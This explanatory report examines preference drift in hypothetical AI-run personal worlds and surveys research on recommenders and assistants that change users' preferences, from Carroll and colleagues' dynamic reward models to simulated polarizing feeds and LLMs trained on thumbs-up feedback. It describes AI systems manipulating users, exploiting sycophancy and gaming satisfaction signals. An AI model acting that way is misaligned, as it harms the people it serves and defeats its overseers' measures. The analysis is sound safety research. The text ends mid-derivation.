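# Preference drift in AI-curated personal worlds that adapt to their occupants

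## What is a personal world, and what would it mean for its occupant's preferences to drift?

A personal world is a simulated environment that an AI runs for one person and keeps adjusting to that person's preferences. Nobody has built one. The idea comes from AI safety research, where it answers a question about disagreement: if a very capable AI is to act on human values, and humans want incompatible things, whose values should it act on? Give each person a separate world, some writers reply, and nobody has to give way. (Political philosophers have made a similar case for letting people sort themselves into many separate communities.)

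The person who lives in such a world is its occupant. People's tastes and convictions depend partly on their surroundings, and a personal world might make up nearly all of its occupant's surroundings for decades. It could therefore change the preferences it is meant to satisfy. Preference drift is any change over time in what a person wants or values, whether or not anyone intended it.

### A universe for each person

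In *Personal Universes* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy proposed personal worlds as a way to avoid part of the value alignment problem, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what people value. Yampolskiy divides this problem into three tasks: extracting the values of individual people, combining them into a set acceptable to all, and encoding the result in a working system. *Personal Universes* assumes that some method of extraction will succeed and leaves encoding aside. It addresses the combining step, which Yampolskiy considers the hardest.

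Merging human values is difficult partly for philosophical reasons. Yampolskiy reads centuries of moral philosophy as evidence that any merger will probably sacrifice somebody's interests. There is also a mathematical difficulty, which Condorcet's paradox from voting theory illustrates. Suppose three people must share one world. Ann would like a village best, then a city, then wilderness. Ben's order is city, wilderness, village, and Cleo's is wilderness, village, city. Two of the three prefer the village to the city, two prefer the city to the wilderness, and two prefer the wilderness to the village. Whichever one the AI builds, two people would vote to replace it with another.

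Yampolskiy proposes giving each person a separate world instead of combining everyone's preferences. A superintelligent AI (one far more capable than any human) would run each "Individual Simulated Universe" in enough detail that the occupant could not tell it from physical reality. Ann gets her village and Cleo her wilderness. The occupant might be a biological human whose body robots look after, or a software emulation of a human mind. The other inhabitants might be characters with no inner life. A world can be dangerous or competitive if its occupant wants that, with the difficulty rising to match the occupant's skill, as in a video game. Yampolskiy concludes that this arrangement is better than a shared compromise for everyone except those who want other people to have less suitable worlds. *Metaverse*, a later journal version of the paper, still assumes that people's preferences can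 be extracted.

### What the proposal assumes about change

These worlds adjust "dynamically" to a personal version of coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 term for, roughly, what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. Yampolskiy expects the occupants to change too. They may visit other people's worlds and adopt new values they discover there, after which their own worlds adapt to those values. Two people may also decide to share a world, even though it will suit each of them less well, as long as each can get a "divorce". The proposal therefore allows preferences to change, and what matters is the source of the change.

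An AI that keeps adjusting a world needs to measure how well it is doing, and Yampolskiy concedes that measures of user satisfaction are hard to design and easy to abuse. He suggests asking occupants for feedback inside the simulation, while they watch a recording of themselves from outside it, or after they have tried other simulations. Other conscious agents could also review the world. All of these methods except the outside review rely on the judgment of someone the world has already had time to shape.

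An AI can raise a score that comes from a person either by improving the world or by changing the person until the same world scores better. Yampolskiy rules out the second by assuming a well-aligned AI that "will not attempt to directly hack the agent to game the feedback score". This report examines that assumption, whose scope depends on what counts as "directly". Editing an emulated mind so that it reports bliss is plainly hacking. Choosing, every day for forty years, which people the occupant meets and which of the occupant's efforts succeed is not hacking in any ordinary sense, but it might change the occupant just as much.

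Some features that Yampolskiy counts in the proposal's favour also look weaker once the occupant can change. An "undo button" would let people reverse experiences they regret, but someone whose values have shifted may feel no regret. Yampolskiy thinks it would probably be desirable for occupants to forget that they are in a simulation, which would spare them solipsism syndrome, the sense that nothing outside one's own mind is real. However, an occupant who has forgotten cannot allow for the fact that a system picked the day's events. Yampolskiy also lists as a benefit that an AI's failure would stay inside one simulated universe, but that would not protect the occupant of that universe.

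### Preferences, values and what a system can measure

A preference is a ranking of some options above others, such as tea above coffee. A value is a lasting commitment about what matters, and many preferences follow from it. Someone who values honesty will tend to prefer a blunt friend to a charming liar, and a newspaper that displays its corrections prominently to one that hides them.

A person's preferences can change while their values stay the same. A father who values his daughter's happiness stops wanting piano lessons for her once he learns that she hates them. Conversely, a woman may keep visiting her mother every Sunday out of habit long after she has stopped caring about her, and an observer who sees only the visits will not notice the change. Most people would mind losing a value far more than a change in their taste in novels, but choices, which a system can record most easily,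 are a poor guide to which has happened.

The system records a satisfaction signal and tries to increase it. This signal could be clicks, time spent, ratings or reported happiness. Yampolskiy's stated target is what the occupant would want after long reflection. No instrument measures this, so a working system would have to use a proxy.

Drift also has to be measured against a baseline, because people's preferences change without AI as they age, marry, lose friends and read books. The relevant one is the inaction baseline, which is how a person's preferences would have developed without the system. Nobody can observe this for a single occupant, because the person lives only once. Yampolskiy mentions copying an emulated person into several independent simulations to multiply experiences, which would at least allow a comparison between worlds. Researchers who study existing systems instead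 compare groups of people, some with the system and some without it or with a different version.

### Four ways it could go

Entrenchment, which some writers call lock-in, means that a person's values stay the same because the person stops revising them. For example, a man might enter his world at thirty, sure that people should be judged by how hard they work. Every character he meets confirms this belief, so by seventy he has never had a reason to reconsider it. The complaint in this case is that his values have not changed, so strictly speaking it is not drift.

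Homogenization is the loss of differences between people's values or tastes. For example, one occupant might arrive loving mountaineering and another loving church music. If praise and easy victories reliably score well in both worlds, each AI could supply more of them until the two occupants want much the same thing.

People could equally grow further apart. Suppose two sisters disagree mildly about how strictly to keep their religion. Each sister's world follows her leaning a small step at a time, and after twenty years neither can see how anyone could want to live as the other does.

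People would welcome some changes in their preferences. Suppose a woman who finds opera tedious tells the AI that runs her personal world that she would like to understand opera. The AI gives her a patient teacher and a good seat, and she comes to love it. This is an easy case because she asked for the change beforehand and is glad of it afterwards. Cases where only the later self approves are harder, because the change itself may have produced the approval.

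A single history can fit more than one of these descriptions. The mountaineer and the music lover might converge on praise and easy victories and then stay that way for life, which would make them both homogenized and entrenched. It helps to separate within-person variety, the range of things one person consumes, considers or values, from between-person variety, how much people differ from one another. Each of the sisters may encounter a narrower range of ideas every year while the differences between them grow. A study would need to measure both kinds of variety to detect both changes.

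### What exists in late 2026

Several products now resemble parts of a personal world. Genie 4 comes closest to the simulation itself. It is a world model, which *Project Genie* (Rivas, Breece and Chambers, 2026) describes as a system that predicts how an environment evolves and how actions affect it. Google opened it to eligible AI Ultra subscribers on November 18 (Rivas and Kumar, *Genie 4 is now available*, 2026). According to Google DeepMind's *Genie 4*, users can explore a realistic scene, change it in plain language as they go and talk with its characters, but only for about a minute at a time. Details shift as the simulation runs, and worlds with several users remain a research problem. Other products learn about the user. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, dated December 2, describes personal agents that "learn what matters to you" and find ways to help before anyone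 asks. OpenAI has also given ChatGPT a memory of the user's preferences, projects and constraints that carries over to new conversations. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) presents a rival agent that suggests ideas and helps people meet their goals without waiting for instructions. Vibes, Meta's feed of AI-generated videos, offers scenery that an AI both makes and selects. Users can post no other kind of video there, and *Introducing Vibes* (2025) promised that the feed would become more personalized over time. A personal world would need all of this in one system. It would also change according to the AI's own running estimate of what suits its occupant, whereas a Genie scene changes because its user types a request.

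Feeds already do that kind of unrequested adjusting, which is why much of the evidence on drift comes from them. A feed is run by a recommender, a system that chooses which items to show a person, usually based on that person's past behaviour. A typical recommender predicts how likely the person is to click on each of many candidate items or watch it to the end. It puts the highest-scoring items at the top and uses what the person does next to improve its predictions. Mehrotra's *Meta used AI to make your Instagram feed harder to quit* (2026) reports that Meta's latest recommendation models for Instagram are better at predicting what people will watch next, and that the company credits them with an increase in time spent scrolling. Time spent is a satisfaction signal in the sense above, though a loose one, since people can scroll for an hour and regret it.

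A recommender this simple looks for the item that will do best now. A system that uses reinforcement learning can plan further ahead. It tries actions, receives a number after each one (the reward), and shifts towards the actions that bring the most reward in total. For a feed or a personal world, the reward would be the satisfaction signal. The designers decide how much later rewards count. The system's optimization horizon is how far ahead it counts results when it chooses an action.

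A made-up case shows how much the horizon matters. Suppose a system can fill someone's evenings with either a different film each night, which always scores 8, or a long serial whose slow first episode scores 5 and whose later episodes each score 9. A system with a horizon of one evening picks the film. Over ten evenings, the films score 80 in total and the serial scores 5 + 9 × 9 = 86, so a system that looks ten evenings ahead picks the serial.

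Designers often use a gradual version of the same thing, in which rewards count for less the later they come. The system then maximizes

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is tonight's reward, r₂ is tomorrow's, and γ (the discount factor) is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0 only tonight counts. If the evenings go on indefinitely, the films are worth 8/(1 − γ) and the serial (5 + 4γ)/(1 − γ), so the serial wins as soon as γ is above 0.75. The sums come out the same whatever makes the later evenings score higher: the serial may get better, or the viewer may have become easier to please.

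## Why would a system built to satisfy someone change what they want?

Even if nobody programmed it to, a system has an incentive to make viewers easier to please if its objective includes their future satisfaction and its choices have some effect on how they will judge things later.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Alice, who has health problems. She asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. But its developers trained it to maximize her future satisfaction. Soothing her worries about her health would satisfy her more than constantly encouraging her to eat well, so the assistant does that and supports her fast-food habit. Alice ends up truly satisfied, though she might have been horrified by this outcome when she made the request.

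### A decision process in which the person can change

AI researchers usually model a series of choices as a Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state, the AI takes an action, the world moves to a new state with a certain probability, and a reward function gives the step a score. The reward function never changes. Carroll and colleagues drop that restriction. Their version, the dynamic reward Markov decision process, has these parts:

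- S, the possible states of the world;
- Θ, the possible cognitive states of the person;
- A, the actions the AI can take;
- T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ), the probability that the world and the person will be in states sₜ₊₁ and θₜ₊₁ at the next step, given their present states and the AI's action;
- R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θ), the score that a person in cognitive state θ gives to a step.

A cognitive state includes whatever affects how a person scores events, so it covers beliefs and moods as well as preferences. When Alice's worry fades, her cognitive state changes even if she still values being healthy. T depends on the AI's action, so the AI can change the person as well as the world. Since each θ has its own scores, the same event can score higher after the AI changes the person than it did before.

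A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Before anyone can call one policy the best, they have to decide whose scores count. Real-time reward judges each moment by the preferences the person has at that moment:

U = Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θₜ), adding over t = 0, 1, …, H − 1

where H is the optimization horizon. This seems respectful, since the person living through a moment is the one who judges it. Feeds that use reinforcement learning pursue something close to it without anyone having argued for it. Each click comes from the user as they are when they click, and the system adds up the clicks. (Initial reward, which judges every moment by the preferences the person had at the start, tends to hold the person there instead.)

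Carroll and colleagues measure influence against the inaction baseline, which they get from an inaction policy, π₀, under which the AI does nothing at every step. An objective creates an influence incentive if

P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | π*) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | π₀)

for every policy π* that maximizes it. In other words, the AI cannot get the top score and also leave the person to develop as they would have done without it. The definition covers side effects. If the best-scoring policy happens to change the person for some unrelated reason, that counts too, whereas earlier definitions covered only cases where the change was a means to the score.

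### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Bob dislikes conspiracy theories. At each step the AI can show him some, which makes him a believer or keeps him one, or it can do nothing, in which case he goes back to his ordinary outlook. The ordinary Bob scores the first showing at −100. By the next step he is a believer, and he scores every further showing at +100. Over H steps, constant influence therefore brings

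−100 + 100(H − 1) = 100(H − 2)

Compared with leaving Bob alone, influencing him changes the total reward by −100 over one step, 0 over two and +100 over three. Under real-time reward, an AI that looks at least three steps ahead will therefore turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

Carroll and colleagues give a more benign example with the same structure. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can either nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While tired, she rates a nudge at −100 and being left alone at +10. Once she has energy, she rates each nudge at +100.

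| Steps | Total if the AI nudges every time | Total if it leaves her alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 10 | 800 | 100 |

Many people will want the AI to nudge Diana and to leave Bob alone, although the numbers in the two cases are nearly the same. Carroll and colleagues infer that a person's scores may not be enough to determine how the AI should act, even if it knows all of them perfectly.

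A defender of real-time reward might reply that if the numbers are right, the AI should convert Bob, because one bad step is followed by any number of good ones. But this assumes that the ordinary Bob's −100 and the believer's +100 measure the same thing, which philosophers dispute. It also assumes that neither exaggerates. If the ordinary Bob knows how the sum works, he can raise his objection to −10,000, so that even a hundred steps of influence could not make up for it. The believer can then raise his +100, and neither has any reason to stop exaggerating.

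Theorem 1 in the same paper covers a broader class of cases, so the result doesn't depend on the particular numbers in Bob's case. In this class, nothing happens by chance. The person has two possible reward functions and starts with the first, and one particular action by the AI permanently switches them to the second. Real-time reward creates an influence incentive, once the horizon is long enough, if the AI could sustain a higher average score per step after the switch than the best average it could sustain forever without it. The difference can be small, as long as it is at least some fixed amount.

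The AI loses points once by changing what its occupant wants, then gains points at every later step. If it loses C points in total and gains g points per step, it makes up the loss after C/g steps. At a hundredth of a point per day, making up a loss of 100 points takes 10,000 days, or about 27 years. That change would never be worthwhile for a feed that plans a week ahead, but it would be for an AI that plans for its occupant's whole life.

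### Why a shorter horizon is not a cure

An obvious response is to make the system short-sighted, which removes some of its influence. A system that plans two steps ahead cannot plan a change that takes ten, and it has less time to make up for any initial loss from the changes it can make.

Clickbait gets a click now, but its misleading headline leaves the reader disillusioned with the feed, so later recommendations do worse. A system that optimizes only one step ahead ignores that later loss and picks the clickbait, changing the user for the worse. A system with a longer horizon serves ordinary news, because the later loss outweighs the click. Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. They also sketch a feed in which a longer horizon removes the incentive to serve clickbait but creates an incentive to addict users, since an addiction takes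 time to build.

A longer horizon does not always make influence more attractive, either. In one of their worked cases, influence scores −10 at each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on, falling by 1 each step, while leaving the person alone scores 1 at every step. Over five steps, influence totals 4 points and leaving the person alone totals 5. Influence is ahead by 10 to 6 over six steps and by 19 to 15 over fifteen, but behind by 15 to 16 over sixteen. A designer who lengthened the horizon from five steps to ten would therefore create an incentive to influence the person, and extending it to twenty would remove that incentive.

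A designer may also fail to make the system short-sighted. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies learners meant to optimize only their immediate performance. A recommender that predicts clicks can become more accurate by modeling its users better or by making them more predictable. The paper calls the incentive to make users more predictable hidden when the learner behaves as if it did not exist, and examines what would make the learner act on it.

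One test by Krueger and colleagues is a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Defecting always adds half a point to the current round and takes one point from the next. An agent that counts only the current round should defect every time, and ordinary short-sighted learners did. The researchers then added an outer loop, which trains many learners side by side and at intervals replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Learners that happened to cooperate had better rounds, so the loop tended to copy them. Large populations often ended up cooperating, although each learner still trained only on the current round. Cooperation is harmless in this game, but it gives up reward now for more later, which the designers had tried to rule out. Even without an outer loop, one common learning method, set to ignore the future, kept cooperating 80–90% of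 the time in three runs out of five.

Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news feed. Seeing an article on a topic always raised a user's interest in that topic, and how often users returned depended on how well the top article suited them. With the outer loop, the recommender predicted clicks more accurately and users' interests drifted faster and further. The extra drift appeared only among learners with more than 60% accuracy, which suggests that weaker ones could not exploit the opportunity. As a remedy, they repeatedly moved learners between copies of the environment so that no learner would benefit from changes it had made. This worked in the simple tests but failed in the news feed.

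Companies often do something similar to the outer loop by hand. A firm might run several versions of a feed for a few months and keep the one whose users come back most. Even if every version optimized only for the next click, the firm would still be selecting for effects that take months to appear.

### What optimizers did when they could change people

The best-known experiments on this question date from 2020 to 2024, and most are small simulations.

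*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) simulates a feed that makes 30 recommendations, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. Each simulated user has a probability of clicking on each source. The "strong left" user starts at 0.4 for left-wing articles and 0.1 for the other two. Articles from the opposing side make a user more partisan, up to a maximum click probability of 0.75. The recommender has no access to this rule and receives a reward only for engagement.

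Kasirzadeh and Evans trained the recommender with Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that estimates how much total reward will follow from each action. With left-wing users, the trained recommender learned their preferences in roughly the first quarter of the sequence. In the second quarter it showed them mostly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on. It then showed them left-wing articles, which they clicked on more often than before. For the strong left user, each right-wing article loses about 0.3 of an expected click, and once the user reaches the maximum, each left-wing article gets 0.35 more expected clicks than it did at the start. The recommender exploited polarization with four of the five types of user, all but the centrist.

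Their test for "user tampering" is useful beyond this experiment. They ask whether the same training would have produced different recommendations if recommendations had no effect on users' preferences. If so, the system is exploiting its influence. They also distinguish user tampering from tampering with the reward function. In a feed, the rule that turns clicks into points stays as the designers wrote it, and the user is part of the environment in which the system earns those points. Yampolskiy's ban on direct hacking does not obviously exclude user tampering. The recommender only chose articles, and the users clicked on them because they wanted to read them.

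*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022), which came before the paper about Bob, simulated users' tastes as directions on a circle. All the users started near 130 degrees. At each step they saw a selection of items and usually picked one that suited them. Following a model from economics, their tastes then moved towards ones they expected the feed to satisfy. Carroll and colleagues also made users in two regions of the circle choose less randomly, so that a recommender could get more engagement from anyone who ended up there.

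A recommender trained with reinforcement learning drove users' preferences to one spot, far from where they began. A short-sighted recommender pushed them the same way but less strongly. Under random recommendations, which stood in for having no recommender, preferences stayed fairly spread out and drifted towards a different region.

Carroll and colleagues penalized unwanted preference shifts by scoring each item a user picked against the user's current preferences, their starting preferences and the preferences they would have had with random recommendations. They trained a new recommender to maximize the sum of the three scores, weighted equally. A recommender that changes people's preferences a lot does well on the first score but badly on the other two.

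| Recommender | Current preferences | Starting preferences | Preferences under random recommendations | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Reinforcement learning with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

On the combined score, plain reinforcement learning did 35% worse than the short-sighted recommender, which did 40% worse than the penalized one. Plain reinforcement learning still did best on engagement. The comparison slightly favors the penalized recommender, because the researchers graded it on the same sum they had trained it to maximize. Carroll and colleagues describe its loss of engagement as slight, but a fall from 7.49 to 5.28 is about 30%, which a company that depends on engagement would notice, and it leaves the penalized system below the short-sighted one.

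Real recommenders can record clicks but not preferences, so Carroll and colleagues trained a second model to infer preferences from past choices, given an assumption about how people choose. They then trained recommenders on users simulated with that model. When they tested the results on the original users, the penalized system still scored 15.52, compared with 3.36 for the unpenalized one. A designer who wanted to shift people's preferences could use the same technique to train a system on simulated users before deploying it to real ones.

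Language models offer a less artificial case. In the talk *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, Carroll (2024) described using reinforcement learning to get a safety-trained model more thumbs up from users. The full write-up is *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). The reward went up, but in rare cases the model also behaved harmfully. Carroll's example is a user whose methamphetamine addiction was recorded in the model's memory. These results are evidence that training on approval can produce manipulation, but counting thumbs up cannot establish whether the manipulation also changes what people want.

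More recent work has begun to follow real people over time. In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk from the AI Security Institute, Gausen (2025) reports an addiction-like pattern in which people seek more AI companionship while enjoying it less. A system that measured satisfaction by time spent would record this as success. Gausen also worries about training that optimizes for short-term preferences, the same problem that produces clickbait.

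### How far the simulations carry

A sceptic can fairly object that the researchers built the means of changing preferences into their models. Krueger and colleagues stress that users' interests shift "by construction" in their simulated news feed, and Kasirzadeh and Evans call their model of polarization greatly simplified. Carroll and colleagues say they chose a set-up for their 2022 simulation in which reinforcement learning would act on its incentive to change users' preferences, and that not every real setting will be like that.

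The simulations model people differently. In Krueger and colleagues' feed, an article makes a user more interested in its topic. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's feed, an article from the other side pushes the user further towards their own. Both effects might occur in different people or on different subjects, but a recommender that relied on the wrong one would push its users in the wrong direction. In all the simulations, the optimizer used whatever means it had of influencing users. That is good evidence about how optimizers behave, but very little evidence about which means would work on real people, or how strongly.

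Many deployed recommenders also optimize only for the near term. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that this had traditionally been the case, though optimizing for long-term engagement was a growing trend, and that nobody had yet measured how much recommenders manipulate preferences in practice. Kasirzadeh and Evans noted that Facebook had begun to use reinforcement learning in its recommendations. The clickbait example and the outer loop make a short horizon only partly reassuring, but they do not show that any particular feed is changing its users' preferences.

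A system can also have an incentive to change what people want without ever discovering it. Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender could practise repeatedly on simulated users, in sequences that ended after 30 recommendations. A real change of values may take years and also depend on illness, friendships and news, so a system would have trouble working out which of its actions had contributed. This seems to me the best reason to doubt that today's feeds have learned elaborate long-term strategies for reshaping people.

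### What a personal world would change

A personal world would weaken most of these objections. A feed controls only which articles or videos a user sees, while the AI that runs a personal world also chooses the occupant's neighbours, their setbacks and the outcome of their efforts. In the model's terms, this AI has far more actions, so it can produce cognitive states that no sequence of articles could.

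The AI would also face little competition from other influences. Bob returns to his ordinary outlook whenever the AI stops showing him conspiracy theories, perhaps because he has a sister who laughs at them. In a personal world, the AI would determine whether he has a sister and what she laughs at. It could then change his mind without constantly reinforcing the change, so influencing him would take less effort and his case would be closer to the permanent switch in Theorem 1. Learning would also be easier without outside events, because the AI could identify the cause of nearly everything that happened to the occupant.

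The AI could plan over an occupant's whole lifetime. It cannot learn a forty-year strategy by trying it thousands of times on the same person, but it could learn from other occupants or practise on a model of the occupant, as the recommenders in the 2022 simulation did. If the occupant were a software emulation, the AI might be able to practise on copies.

The AI has an incentive to change what the occupant wants when its target is a satisfaction signal from the occupant as they are now. It would have no such incentive if it really pursued what the occupant would want after long reflection.

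A very long horizon would at least discourage anything like clickbait. An AI that counted forty years of scores would avoid it, because an occupant who felt cheated would give low scores for a long time afterwards. But the AI would have no such reason to avoid changes that the occupant never came to regret, such as the one Alice's assistant made, which left her satisfied.

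## Could a world freeze its occupant's values instead of moving them?

An AI has less to gain from changing its occupant's preferences if it ignores the changed preferences. Initial reward does this by scoring every moment with the person's starting preferences, replacing θₜ with θ₀ in Carroll and colleagues' formula for real-time reward. Alice's assistant would have to keep refusing her fast food even if she changed her mind, because that was what she wanted when she made the request.

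Initial reward also works well for the ordinary Bob, since the AI leaves him alone. But if Bob already believes in conspiracy theories when the AI first measures his preferences, its best policy is to keep showing them to him, which keeps him a believer. If he lost his belief by chance and wanted the AI to stop, the AI would convert him again, because it would still be using the preferences it measured at the start.

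Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". They adapt the term from "value lock-in", which earlier writers applied to whole societies, to describe one person dealing with one system. In another of their examples, Charlie uses a therapy chatbot and at first endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought. A chatbot that serves Charlie's initial preferences may encourage those patterns even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

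Lock-in can also work by keeping people away from experiences that would change their values. Carroll and colleagues imagine a version of the video game *Overcooked* in which a human and a robot run a kitchen. The human can put onions into pots or carry finished soups to the counter, and doing either job makes them like it more. A player who starts out caring only about soups has an onion preference of 0 on a scale from 0 to 1, and handling a single onion would raise it to ½. At one point the player could easily drop an onion into a pot while passing, which would help the team's score. A robot serving the player's initial preferences would block the way, because a player who came to like onions would spend less time on soups. A personal world could do this far less visibly, for example by ensuring that an occupant who arrived indifferent to music never meets anyone who plays.

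Initial reward doesn't always keep people's values from changing, though. In an example that Carroll and colleagues take from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. His AI encourages him, and he becomes a poet and hates it. The AI keeps encouraging him because it is still scored by his original ambition, even though his preferences have changed completely.

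### Asking again later

Carroll and colleagues point out that asking people again every so often and retraining the AI on their new answers may not fix the problem, because Bob the believer will say that he wants more conspiracy theories.

They also consider an AI that makes a new plan at every step, using the person's current preferences. It leaves the ordinary Bob alone and keeps the believer a believer. This is still better than never asking again, because the AI would notice and stop if something else changed Bob's mind. Retraining therefore helps only to the extent that something other than the AI can change the person between measurements, and a personal world would contain very little that could.

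Asking occupants what they prefer can also change their answer. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review decades of evidence that people partly construct their preferences while expressing them. For example, people view a medical treatment more favourably when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, although the numbers are equivalent. People also tend to value an option more once they have chosen it, especially if their original preference was weak. An occupant who chose a quiet life with only a slight preference for it might endorse it more firmly at every yearly review, partly because they had chosen it before.

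### A model of values that fall behind

Bob's AI works to keep him as he is. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, show how an assistant could hold people back without any such plan, just by being faithful to a slightly outdated picture of them. They simulate 1,000 people, each with a personal assistant, in a society whose norms keep changing. Three lists of numbers describe each pair:

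- V, the person's values, as positions on 60 axes;
- M, the assistant's model of those values;
- E, the environment, meaning the values that would currently serve the person best in their society.

At each step the lists change as follows:

M becomes M + λ(V − M)

V becomes V + α(M − V) + w(E − V) + a pull from other people + a little random exploration

The assistant closes a fraction λ of the gap between its model of a person and the person's values, and the person closes a fraction w of the gap between their values and what the environment rewards. In the equations, α, which the paper calls "alignment strength", is how strongly the assistant pulls people towards its model of them. That model is a running average of the person's past values, so the assistant always pulls them towards values they held before. For example, if a woman starts to care less about her career, her assistant might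 keep filling her diary with networking events, and going to them might keep her ambitious.

Suppose that E moves in one direction at a steady speed v, and leave out other people and random exploration. Eventually V and M move at speed v too, trailing behind. For M to keep up, λ(V − M) must equal v, so the assistant trails the person by v/λ. Substituting this into the rule for V gives

E − V = v(α + λ)/(λw)

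The multiplier (α + λ)/(λw) is how many steps out of date the person is. With the paper's default values, λ = 0.1 and w = 0.05, it is 20 when the assistant has no influence (α = 0), 40 at the default α of 0.1, and 120 at an α of 0.5.

| α | Steps the person is behind | Steps the assistant is behind | Share of a sudden change still to make up after 120 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 30 | 0.2% |
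| 0.1 | 40 | 50 | 6% |
| 0.5 | 120 | 130 | 37% |

(The last column also follows from the update rules, starting with a person and an assistant who were both perfectly adapted before the change.)

An assistant that learns faster does much less damage. At an α of 0.5, raising λ from 0.1 to 1 cuts the person's lag from 120 steps to 30. Tomašev and colleagues also prove that, under steady change, the combined error of person and assistant always grows with α, so the best assistant has no influence. This result depends heavily on the model's set-up, because the assistant can only pull the person toward values they have already held, which can only do harm when society keeps moving.

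### Sudden changes and the trust trap

Societies also change abruptly, so Tomašev and colleagues moved E by 0.8 units in a random direction and counted the steps until average utility (how well values fit the environment) returned to 90% of its earlier level. Recovery took longer when α was higher. Across many settings, it slowed sharply when α was above about 0.25 and λ was below about 0.1, meaning that the assistant was persuasive but had an outdated picture of its user.

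In a separate run, Tomašev and colleagues moved E by 1.5 units at step 30 and ended the run at step 150. People with an α of 0.1 were badly adapted for a while and then recovered quickly. The paper describes those with an α of 0.5 as trapped, but they would not be trapped forever, because it also proves that the effects of any single shock die away as long as people keep learning from their environment. At an α of 0.5, a bit over a third of the shock would remain after the 120 steps left in the run, and it would keep shrinking. Such a long delay could still matter a great deal to someone with one lifetime, but the steps have no fixed length in days or years, so nobody can say how long it would be.

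People might be expected to abandon an assistant that was holding them back. In the model, the probability that a person uses the assistant is

P = exp(−γd²)

where d is the distance between V and M, and γ, set to 5, is how sensitive people are to a mismatch. This depends only on how well the assistant matches the person. Under steady change d is v/λ, which has no α in it. At the default speed of 0.002 per step, d is 0.02 and people use the assistant 99.8% of the time, whether they are 40 steps out of date or 120. Tomašev and colleagues call this a "trust trap": the assistant seems to understand its user perfectly because both of them are out of date together.

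Sycophancy, the tendency of an AI system to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interest, makes the mismatch harder to see. The paper represents it with a number s between 0 and 1 that shrinks the mismatch people perceive, so that P = exp(−γ(1 − s)d²). At a distance of 1, a person uses the assistant less than 1% of the time when s is 0, and 61% of the time when s is 0.9.

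In this part of the model, how often people use the assistant affects how well their tasks turn out, but the pull on their values stays at α even if they have stopped using it. The equations therefore show how sycophancy keeps people using a bad assistant, but only suggest that it would also hold their values in place for longer.

### What happens to a whole population

Tomašev and colleagues then let the best values differ from person to person and hold the environment still. Once everything has settled, each assistant has caught up with its user, M equals V, and the assistant's pull disappears. Where people end up depends on how strongly they influence each other compared with how fast they learn from their own surroundings. Take two people whose best values are +1 and −1 on some axis. If each pulls the other with strength u, they settle at

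±w/(w + 2u)

With no social influence, both people reach the values that suit them. When social influence, u, is 0.05, the same as w, they settle at +⅓ and −⅓. As u grows, both approach 0, which suits neither. The paper calls this "normative mode collapse". The average loss, measured as squared distance from each person's best values, approaches the variance of those best values, so the loss is larger in a more diverse society.

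The assistants don't cause this collapse, and giving each person their own world would prevent it by setting u to zero, which is a point in favour of Yampolskiy's proposal. But Tomašev and colleagues describe two other ways the same result can happen without contact between people. In one, developers build a fixed set of values, C, into every assistant. If C is neutral on the axis and pulls on each assistant's model as strongly as the user does, the two people end up at +½ and −½ at the default settings. In the other, the assistants train on each other's output, and their models of two unconnected users drift together.

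So far the environment has moved regardless of what people value. Tomašev and colleagues also model norms that partly follow people, which seems more realistic because a society's norms depend on what its members will accept. Assistants that slow people down then slow the norms as well. Suppose norms follow people at a rate of 0.05, the same rate at which people follow norms. If assistants have no influence, society changes at half the speed that outside pressures alone would produce. That fraction falls to a third at an α of 0.1 and a seventh at 0.5. The researchers call this "double stagnation". It can look harmless by the measure of fit, because people who hold back their society don't fall as far behind it.

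### Closing the world

The person in the model always learns partly from an environment, E, that the assistant doesn't control. Tomašev and colleagues reduce E's influence by supposing that people see part of the world through their assistant. The person then learns from (1 − φ)E + φM, where M is what the assistant shows them and φ is the share of the world it filters. At the default settings, the lag rises from 40 steps with no filtering to 90 when φ is 0.5, 490 when it is 0.9, and 4,990 when it is 0.99.

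The paper stops just short of φ = 1. A personal world could reach that value, because the AI would build the occupant's surroundings from its own model of the occupant. Neighbours would admire what the AI thinks the occupant admires, and the projects that succeeded would be the ones it thinks the occupant cares about. The derivation for this closed world, where E equals M, is this reference's own, not Tomašev and colleagues'.

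Write k for α + w. At each step the occupant's values change by k(M − V) and the AI's model changes by λ(V − M). Multiply the first change by λ and the second by k, and they cancel. The quantity λV + kM therefore never changes, while the gap between V and M shrinks by a fraction λ + k at every step. Occupant and AI must settle at

(λV₀ + kM₀)/(λ + k)

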